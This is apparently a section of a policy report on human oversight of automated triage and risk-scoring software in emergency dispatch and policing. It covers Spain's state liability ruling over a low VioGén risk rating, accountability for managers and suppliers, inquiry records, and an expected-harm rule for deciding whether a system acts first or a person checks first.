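Suppose a dispatcher expects 6 deaths in 100 similar cases if she follows the software and 4 if she overrides it. If people would blame her for 20% of the deaths after she followed it and 50% of the deaths after she overrode it, she can expect blame in 1.2 cases by following it and 2 by overriding it. Overriding the software would save two lives but increase her own risk. (These numbers are invented.)

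The participants read short written cases, without the competing expert witnesses or group discussion of a real trial. They also judged cancer doctors, and jurors might be more lenient toward a dispatcher who has seconds to decide.

### The Spanish state's liability for a low rating

Accepting a risk score does not always protect a public authority from liability. On 30 September 2020, Spain's Audiencia Nacional ordered the Interior Ministry to compensate the parents and two young sons of a woman whose husband killed her after police assessed her as facing no appreciable risk. *La responsabilidad patrimonial del Estado por defectuoso control de la valoración* (Magro Servet, 2021), written by a Supreme Court judge, reproduces much of the court's reasoning. It gives the family different names, but the place, dates and events match the killing of Stefany González Escarraman.

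She reported her husband to the Guardia Civil, a national police force, on 17 September 2016. VioGén rated her risk at the lowest of its five levels, which officers could have raised, and a judge refused her a protection order. The following month her husband stabbed her to death in the street in front of their children, according to The Local's *Spanish court orders compensation for gender victim's family* (2020). He was serving a 28-year sentence when he killed himself in May 2020.

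In Spain, the state can be liable for harm caused by a public service even if the service worked normally. The family still had to show that the police assessment contributed to the death, and the state could avoid liability if someone else's conduct was the sole cause. The state's lawyer argued that a police rating did not bind the judge. The Council of State, which advises the government, had recommended rejecting the claim and suggested that the family could claim for judicial error instead.

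The court identified three events that led to the woman's death: her husband's attack, the judge's refusal and the police's failure to recognise the danger. It did not rule on the judge's decision, because claims of judicial error follow a separate procedure. It accepted that the rating was not decisive for the judge and that a higher one might not have saved the woman. But the rating gave the judge specialised information and determined how much protection the police provided.

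The court found that the officers had complied with the protocol but that their assessment was inadequate. It relied heavily on a dissenting opinion from within the Council of State, which listed evidence that the police had missed or ignored:

- A medical report recorded a bruise under her left eye and marks on her neck, while her husband, who claimed that she had attacked him, had no recorded injuries.
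- Officers had not looked for witnesses, although his mother had been present during the attack.
- The woman had told staff at a municipal support office that he had once wanted to kill his first wife with his police gun.
- On 22 September he walked into her interview at that office, and staff saw her tremble and struggle to speak.

The Guardia Civil was in contact with the office six days before her death but did not change the rating.

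The family claimed about €376,000. The court awarded €20,000 to each parent and €70,000 to each son, a total of €180,000. It gave less partly because the husband and the judge had also contributed to the outcome, and partly because the family had not explained how it calculated its losses.

Estévez Mendoza describes the case as one about a calculation error, but the passages that Magro Servet quotes are about what the officers failed to investigate, not how the software weighted their answers. In effect, the state was liable because its officers accepted a low rating despite strong evidence of danger.

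The dissent's argument that the killing proved the rating wrong is weak, because even a group that really is at low risk will include a few people who are later killed. The evidence police could have found before her death is a much better reason to hold the state liable.

The ruling gives the ministry a financial reason to ensure that officers question low scores. It does less to change an individual officer's incentives, because the state pays the compensation. An officer might still find it safer to accept a low score unless managers make clear that he should raise it when the evidence supports a higher one.

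### What suppliers and managers answer for

Managers are responsible for the conditions in which their staff use advice. A manager who gives one person more alerts than they have time to check has in effect decided that some won't be checked properly. Whoever sets an alert threshold is also responsible for the emergencies that fall just below it, if they knew or should have known about them. Elish's account of the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island shows how such decisions can be overlooked. Newspapers blamed the operators, but managers had ignored a filter that kept clogging, and the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank.

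How managers organise work may also affect how much blame their staff receive. In a study of a fictional malpractice case, mock jurors' views of a radiologist's liability depended on how the AI fitted into the radiologist's workflow (Penn State Health News, *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 2026). Hospitals and ambulance services usually design such workflows, rather than the staff who have to follow them.

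Suppliers should tell customers where the software fails, warn them when an update changes its behaviour and correct faults that customers report. *Unsafe at any AUC* argues that suppliers use the phrase "human-in-the-loop" to shift liability to users while disclaiming responsibility for the harm that follows. A disclaimer may be fair if a centre ignores the supplier's instructions and uses a transcription tool to set priorities, but it is much less fair if the supplier knows that dispatchers have ten seconds to check each output.

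Lawsuits may not reach the people most at fault. According to *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, the nearest operator is often the easiest person to sue but not the most culpable.

Sharing responsibility widely creates a different danger, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum discussed as "the problem of many hands". If the supplier, the medical director, the shift manager and the dispatcher all contributed to a death, each can blame the other three. A service can reduce this problem by making one named person responsible for each important decision before it starts using the software. For example, the medical director might be responsible for the threshold and the operations manager for staffing. The dispatcher would still be responsible for what she did with the time and information she had.

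### Records for an inquiry

In the Spanish case, the court said that officers had carried out the required risk assessment, but the dissent it relied on found no trace of the completed forms. Without those forms, investigators cannot tell whether an officer entered the wrong answers or the software gave the right answers too little weight. An inquiry into a death involving an emergency line would need at least the following records.

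| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The call recording and the data the software used | Whether the software had the right facts |
| The software version, its threshold and all scores, including hidden ones | Whether the software missed the danger or the threshold hid it |
| What appeared on the dispatcher's screen, and when she responded | Whether she had a real chance to check |
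| Her reasons for any override | What other evidence she considered |
| Staff on duty and calls waiting | Whether anyone had time to check |
| Who approved the threshold and staffing, and what warnings they received | Whether managers knew about the risk |
| Outcomes of similar calls | Whether the error was part of a pattern |

With these records, investigators could replay the call to other dispatchers without telling them how it ended. If nine out of ten accepted the same low priority under a similar workload, it would be hard to justify blaming only the dispatcher who took the real call, but her conduct would need a closer look if nine out of ten rejected it. Investigators could also change one fact, such as the colour of the patient's lips, to see whether the software's advice changed.

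The patient's family also needs an explanation. Ji observes that research on human oversight usually focuses on the professional using the AI rather than the person whose life the decision affects. A family may not know that software ranked the call, so the service should tell them without being asked.

Detailed records can make the asymmetry of blame worse if managers examine only the overrides that went wrong. A dispatcher who knows this has another reason to accept doubtful advice. Inquiries should therefore examine accepted advice as closely as rejected advice, and services should review overrides that prevented harm.

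## Deciding when a system may act and when it may only advise

An agency has to decide how much authority a system will have before putting it into use, because an inquiry afterward comes too late for a patient who has died. The three main positions are that a person must always decide, that authority should go to whichever decides better, the person or the system, and that no system should enter use until the agency has shown that the whole arrangement works.

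### A person must always decide

Intrado's rule that no AI system may dispatch help by itself is an example of this position. Ramos holds a looser version. He would phase in AI and let it handle routine calls, with dispatchers supervising and stepping in when a call is complex or dangerous, but he wants human judgement to remain central to critical decisions.

The argument for leaving the decision to a person has three premises. Somebody must be able to answer for a death. People can notice facts that the software never received, such as what the neighbours heard. And people who have to decide will use their judgement. The third premise is the weakest, because a dispatcher can approve every alert without reading it.

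The strongest objection to the rule that people must make life-or-death decisions is the automatic defibrillator, because patients would die waiting for a doctor to approve each shock. The rule permits these devices only if regulators' earlier approval counts as the human decision. But then it would also permit software to refuse ambulances without anyone seeing the calls, as long as an official had approved the software years before.

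### Whichever decides better

Engineers have a long-standing method for comparing people with machines. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, proposed choosing between them by expected value, using how often each misses a real failure, how often each raises a false alarm, how common failures are, and the costs and benefits of the results. In its simplest form, the calculation for either one is:

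expected harm per case = base rate × miss rate × M + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate × F

Here M is the harm of a miss and F is the harm of a false alarm. The job goes to the person or the system, whichever has the lower total harm. The assumptions are that results matter more than who produces them, and that someone can measure the results.

The Copenhagen trial shows that the choice between software and dispatchers depends on how bad a missed cardiac arrest is compared with a false alarm, as well as on accuracy. By its figures, for every 1,000 cardiac arrests, the software alone would have recognised 75 more than the dispatchers did but raised about 3,300 more false alarms, or 44 for each extra arrest. The software's decisions were therefore better only if missing an arrest is more than 44 times as bad as a false alarm. Most people would probably accept that ratio, but a service with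 one free ambulance might not.

Raz's critics raise a second objection, that being right more often does not entitle anyone to decide. A third objection is that the results sometimes cannot be measured. In domestic violence cases, for example, police protection changes the outcome that the score predicted.

### No use without proof

The best-known case against relying on human oversight is Green (2021), which surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do the oversight these policies require. Second, as a result, the policies make faulty or controversial algorithms look acceptable and let suppliers and agencies avoid responsibility for the harm those algorithms cause.

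Green would replace human oversight with "institutional oversight" as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, based partly on how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the agency proposed human oversight, it would need evidence that this form of oversight works. The public would then review the agency's justification and evidence, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. After adoption, it would have to monitor how staff used their power to override the algorithm. Seattle's prompts ran for more than two years without public review, so they would not have met these requirements.

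Some later evidence is more favorable to human oversight than Green's assessment. In the two child-protection trials, staff with a score and full discretion got better results than staff without a score. This weakens the case for his general pessimism but supports his proposal, since trials like these are the kind of proof he wants agencies to produce.

A harder objection is that waiting for proof also leads to deaths. An evaluation that ends next year does not help a caller who is on hold for 15 minutes today, and a small centre may never be able to afford one. Some proof also requires live use. The Copenhagen software did well on recordings, but only a trial on live calls showed that dispatchers would make little use of it. A workable version of Green's rule would therefore allow limited trials in which staff can still handle every call without the system. San Diego's first live tests,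 which lasted five minutes at a time, come close to this.

An agency also has to specify what its human overseers should achieve. Gaube and colleagues measure oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, and describe three increasingly demanding ways for people to reduce it. In a handover, people take over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, they notice bad outputs and override them. In what the paper calls synergy, people and the system together outperform either alone. A centre that has tested only whether staff can take over during a breakdown has no evidence that they notice when the system assigns the wrong priorities during normal operation.

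The three positions can be reconciled. An agency can reasonably use expected harm to decide whether a system may act or only advise, as long as it measures the inputs, as Green demands, and a named person is accountable for the values of M and F.

### A rule for checking first

Suppose a system raises an alert. The agency can let the system act at once or have a reviewer check the alert first. Six quantities matter:

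- p, the chance that the alert is right (its positive predictive value)
- F, the harm of acting on a false alarm
- M, the harm of not acting on a true one
- r, the share of false alarms that the reviewer catches
- q, the share of true alarms that the reviewer wrongly rejects
- d, the share of the benefit that the delay destroys.

If the system acts at once, the expected harm is (1 − p)F, because the only mistakes are false alarms. A check removes the share r of that harm. It also creates two new kinds of harm when the alert is true. The reviewer rejects it with probability q and loses the whole benefit M. With probability 1 − q the reviewer accepts it, but the delay has already destroyed the share d of the benefit. Checking first is better when the harm it prevents exceeds the harm it causes:

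(1 − p)rF > p[q + (1 − q)d]M

The table applies this to a possible cardiac arrest and to a camera alert for a gun. All the values are invented, and F and M are in arbitrary units.

| | Sending an ambulance | Sending armed police |
|---|---|---|
| p | 0.2 | 0.01 |
| F | 1 | 20 |
| M | 100 | 100 |
| r | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| q | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| d | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Harm that a check prevents | 0.64 | 17.8 |
| Harm that a check causes | 2.9 | 0.1 |
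| Better choice | Act first | Check first |

Sending ambulances at once is better than checking first, even though four out of five would make a wasted journey, because a short delay does far more harm than a wasted journey. For armed police, 99 alerts in 100 are false and each false alert puts innocent people at risk of being shot, so the benefit of checking first far outweighs the delay.

### The option of ignoring the alert

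Letting a system act and limiting it to advice both assume that somebody should respond. Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) describes a similar decision in medicine, where a doctor can withhold treatment, test first, or treat at once. The doctor should withhold treatment if the disease is too unlikely to justify a test, treat without testing if the probability is above a second, higher threshold, and test if it falls between the two.

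The same method works for alerts. The expected harm of ignoring an alert is pM, and comparing the three options gives these results for the invented values:

| | Sending an ambulance | Sending armed police |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm if staff ignore the alert | 20 | 1.0 |
| Expected harm if they check first | 3.06 | 2.08 |
| Expected harm if the system acts first | 0.8 | 19.8 |
| Ignore the alert if p is below | 0.2% | 2.2% |
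| Act first if p is above | 5.2% | 65% |

When the response to an alert is to send armed police, ignoring alerts does less harm than having a reviewer check them. Real guns are so rare that even if the reviewer catches 90% of false alarms, the harm from the rest outweighs the benefit. With the other values unchanged, checking does less harm than ignoring only if the reviewer catches more than about 95% of false alarms. A school that cannot achieve this would do better without the detector.

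That conclusion is premature because reviewers can choose how strict to be. Mungan's *The Undertesting Bias in Clinical Decision Making* shows that threshold models recommend too little testing when they treat a test's accuracy as fixed. Suppose the reviewer approves an alert only when a gun is clearly visible, and so rejects 99% of false alarms but also 20% of true ones. The expected harm of checking then falls from 2.08 to 0.44, well below the 1.0 from ignoring the alerts. The school should therefore test several standards of review before it gives up on the detector.

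### When ambulances are scarce

The ambulance result depends heavily on F. If a wasted journey leaves another patient waiting, F could be far higher than 1. With the other values unchanged, checking becomes the better choice once F exceeds about 4.5.

English ambulance services learned this without AI when, to meet response-time targets, they often sent vehicles before anyone knew what was wrong. Turner (2017), who evaluated the reform that followed, lists the consequences: several vehicles sent to one patient, crews repeatedly stood down, and long waits for less urgent callers. Call handlers traditionally had up to 60 seconds to assess a call, according to *What's next for England's ambulance services*. Under the reform, they first ask a few questions to identify immediately life-threatening cases and send help to those at once. For all other calls, NHS England (2017) allowed up to 240 seconds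 of assessment before a vehicle had to leave.

*Ambulance Response Programme* (Turner, Jacques and colleagues, 2017) compared pilot services with others that had not yet changed. Of 30 measures, 23 improved, and the first vehicle reached the most urgent patients sooner. The change could free crews and vehicles for an estimated 10,243 more responses a week across England. Services identified no serious incidents caused by the extra checking time, though a few measures got worse for lower-priority calls. The comparison was not randomised, and services may not notice every patient harmed by a delay. Even so, checking the less urgent calls seems to have helped the most urgent patients by freeing ambulances for them.

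The right choice also differs between types of call. *Differences between the dispatch priority assessments of emergency medical dispatchers* (Salminen, Kaartinen and colleagues, 2023) examined 6,416 Finnish ambulance missions from August 2021, in which software generated the priority from the dispatcher's answers. Crews agreed that the case was urgent in 29% of the missions sent as urgent. The figure was 92% for suspected cardiac arrest and 20% for chest pain. If F rose to 10 on a busy night, the upper threshold in the ambulance example would be 36%. The service should then send help at once for a suspected cardiac arrest but check a chest pain call before sending help.

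Sending an ambulance and recalling it later can cause more harm than it prevents. If a recall saves half the harm of a wasted journey and the reviewer makes the same mistakes as before, recalls in the original ambulance example would prevent 0.32 units of harm per alert but cause 1.0, because 5% of the patients who needed the ambulance would lose it. Reviewers should recall a crew only on much stronger evidence than they would need to ask another question.

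### What the rule leaves out

The rule adds up harms to different people, so a large enough value of M can justify almost anything. In the armed-police example, acting first is better if a missed gun is more than about 914 times as bad as sending armed police to innocent people. A parent thinking of a school shooting might accept that ratio. The police would then point guns at innocent teenagers 99 times for every real gun. A calculation that counts the teenagers' fear as one harm among others will not satisfy someone who believes they have a right not to face this without better evidence. An agency can respect such rights by setting limits before it calculates anything, for example that no officer may draw a gun because of an unverified alert alone.

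Averages also hide differences in error rates between groups. *EMCC dispatch priority for trauma patients in Norway* found that older and female patients had higher odds of wrongly receiving a low priority. In the Finnish system, dispatchers could not classify psychiatric symptoms as urgent, although crews judged 19 of those 325 patients to be urgent. A single value of q for all callers would hide both problems, so a service should calculate the rule separately for groups that may fare worse.

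People will disagree about F and M, and no measurement can settle the disagreement, so it helps to ask for their ratio instead of exact values. In the ambulance example, acting first is right if a missed emergency is more than about 22 times as bad as a wasted journey. A medical director can publicly defend a judgment about whether it is. If nearly everyone's ratio is far from 22 on the same side, their remaining disagreement doesn't change the decision.

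The six quantities can also affect one another. When p rises, r may fall, because people check a reliable system less well. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* calls this problem the "automation conundrum". A higher p and a lower r both favour letting the system act first. The rule could therefore support giving the system authority partly because an agency has let its reviewers get worse. Long review queues have a similar effect because they increase d.

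### May a system add help but never withhold it?

A simpler proposal would let software send help, raise a priority or flag a case, but only people could refuse help, lower a priority or close a call. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) applies this idea to humanitarian aid. Its software may build a queue for human review but "may not reject anyone on its own". Nowak trained the software on simulated people and compared its scores with data from four household surveys, but neither step tested how the principle works in practice.

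The proposal is appealing for emergency calls because a patient who is wrongly sent an ambulance will be seen by a crew within minutes, while one who is wrongly refused one may be seen by nobody. *Accuracy of emergency medical service telephone triage* examined calls about suspected Covid-19 during the first wave. Telephone triage identified a lower-risk group, 16% of the patients, who were not sent an ambulance. This saved about 2,000 ambulance journeys, but these patients still had a clinically significant risk of dying or needing organ support.

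The main objection is that when ambulances are scarce, every response the software adds takes an ambulance away from someone else. Suppose a service can handle ten calls an hour and receives nine. If software adds three more responses an hour, the queue grows by two patients every hour, and somebody with a real emergency may wait longer even though the software has refused nobody. Nowak's queue has the same problem, because people at the bottom get nothing if the money runs out first. Nowak accepts that choices about priority are unavoidable at current budgets.

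An emergency response does not always help the person who receives it. A former dispatcher, writing for Police1, argues against letting chatbots call 911 when a user seems suicidal, because software might mistake dark humour or song lyrics for a suicide note and bring police to the door. The dispatcher would prefer that emergency centres receive such warnings as data, so that supervisors can decide whether to treat them as calls.

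A narrower version of the proposal is still workable. Software could add a question or a warning, or place a case in a review queue, as far as staff time allows. It could send ambulances on its own only while enough remain free, say at least three. Below that number, a dispatcher would decide. This follows from the checking rule, since F rises as ambulances become scarce. But ambulances tend to run short when dispatchers are busiest, so the checks would begin when staff have least time for them, and the service would need to keep a reviewer free for those hours. It should also record how long other patients wait after each automatic dispatch, so that it counts delays to their care as well as the help the software adds.

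The ban on withholding help should be stricter. Wrongly closing a call or sending a caller to a nurse line can be fatal and is hard to detect, so a person should confirm either decision whenever an emergency is possible. If a centre has too few staff for this, it should at least measure how many emergencies the software misses and compare that with the harm of leaving callers on hold.

### Detecting drift

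A decision that was right at launch can become wrong as staff change how they use the system, so an agency that has chosen "check first" needs to know whether its reviewers still check. It can track four indicators, and it should measure each for the first time before launch or, if that is impossible, in the first weeks of use.

| Indicator | Warning sign | What it should trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides on planted errors | Staff catch clearly fewer than before | A search for the cause, then a fresh calculation with the new r and q |
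| Time per review | Most reviews are too short for anyone to read the evidence | Fewer alerts or more reviewers, if staff also catch fewer errors |
| Outcomes after overrides | Overrides become rare while system errors do not, or overrides do more harm than good | Easier overrides in the first case, training or tighter limits in the second |
| Performance with the system switched off | Staff do worse than before the system arrived | Regular practice without it |

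Planted errors give the most direct evidence, but small changes in the catch rate can be due to chance. If staff caught 80 of 100 planted errors at the launch and catch 72 of 100 a year later, the drop could easily be chance, but a drop to 65 would be hard to explain that way. The errors also need to vary, because a centre that plants only wrong addresses will learn only whether staff check addresses. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, a study of drivers, warns that people who repeatedly meet the same few failures become practised at spotting those failures.

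The checking rule shows how well reviewers must perform for a review to be worthwhile. In the ambulance example with F at 10, they must catch more than 36% of false alarms. If they catch less than that and the centre cannot improve the review, patients would be better off if the ambulances left at once.

Review times are easy to collect but also easy to misinterpret. If the transcript takes 30 seconds to read and half the reviews last under six seconds, few reviewers can be reading all of it. They may still know from experience which lines matter. If they catch as many planted errors as before, they are probably fast because they are skilled. If they catch fewer, they are probably approving alerts without reading them, and a reminder to be careful is unlikely to help people who have no time.

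When an agency reviews how overrides turned out, it must separate those that added help from those that removed it. As with VioGén's risk levels, removing help requires much stronger evidence than adding it, so many justified decisions to send an ambulance will turn out to have been unnecessary. A manager who simply counted "wrong" overrides would discourage dispatchers from making such decisions. If one kind of override keeps proving right, the fault is probably in the software or its threshold, and the supplier should correct it.

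A centre can test whether staff still have the skill to judge the system's advice by switching the system off, preferably in exercises with recorded calls. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* cites a meta-analysis which found that as systems took over more of a task, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people understood the situation less well and did worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. A centre's everyday results may therefore improve while its ability to cope without the system declines.

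If staff cannot recover that ability, or the agency cannot give them time to use it, the system is no longer advisory, even if the agency still classifies it that way. The agency should then test the system as an authoritative one, assuming that nobody will catch its errors, and withdraw it if it fails.
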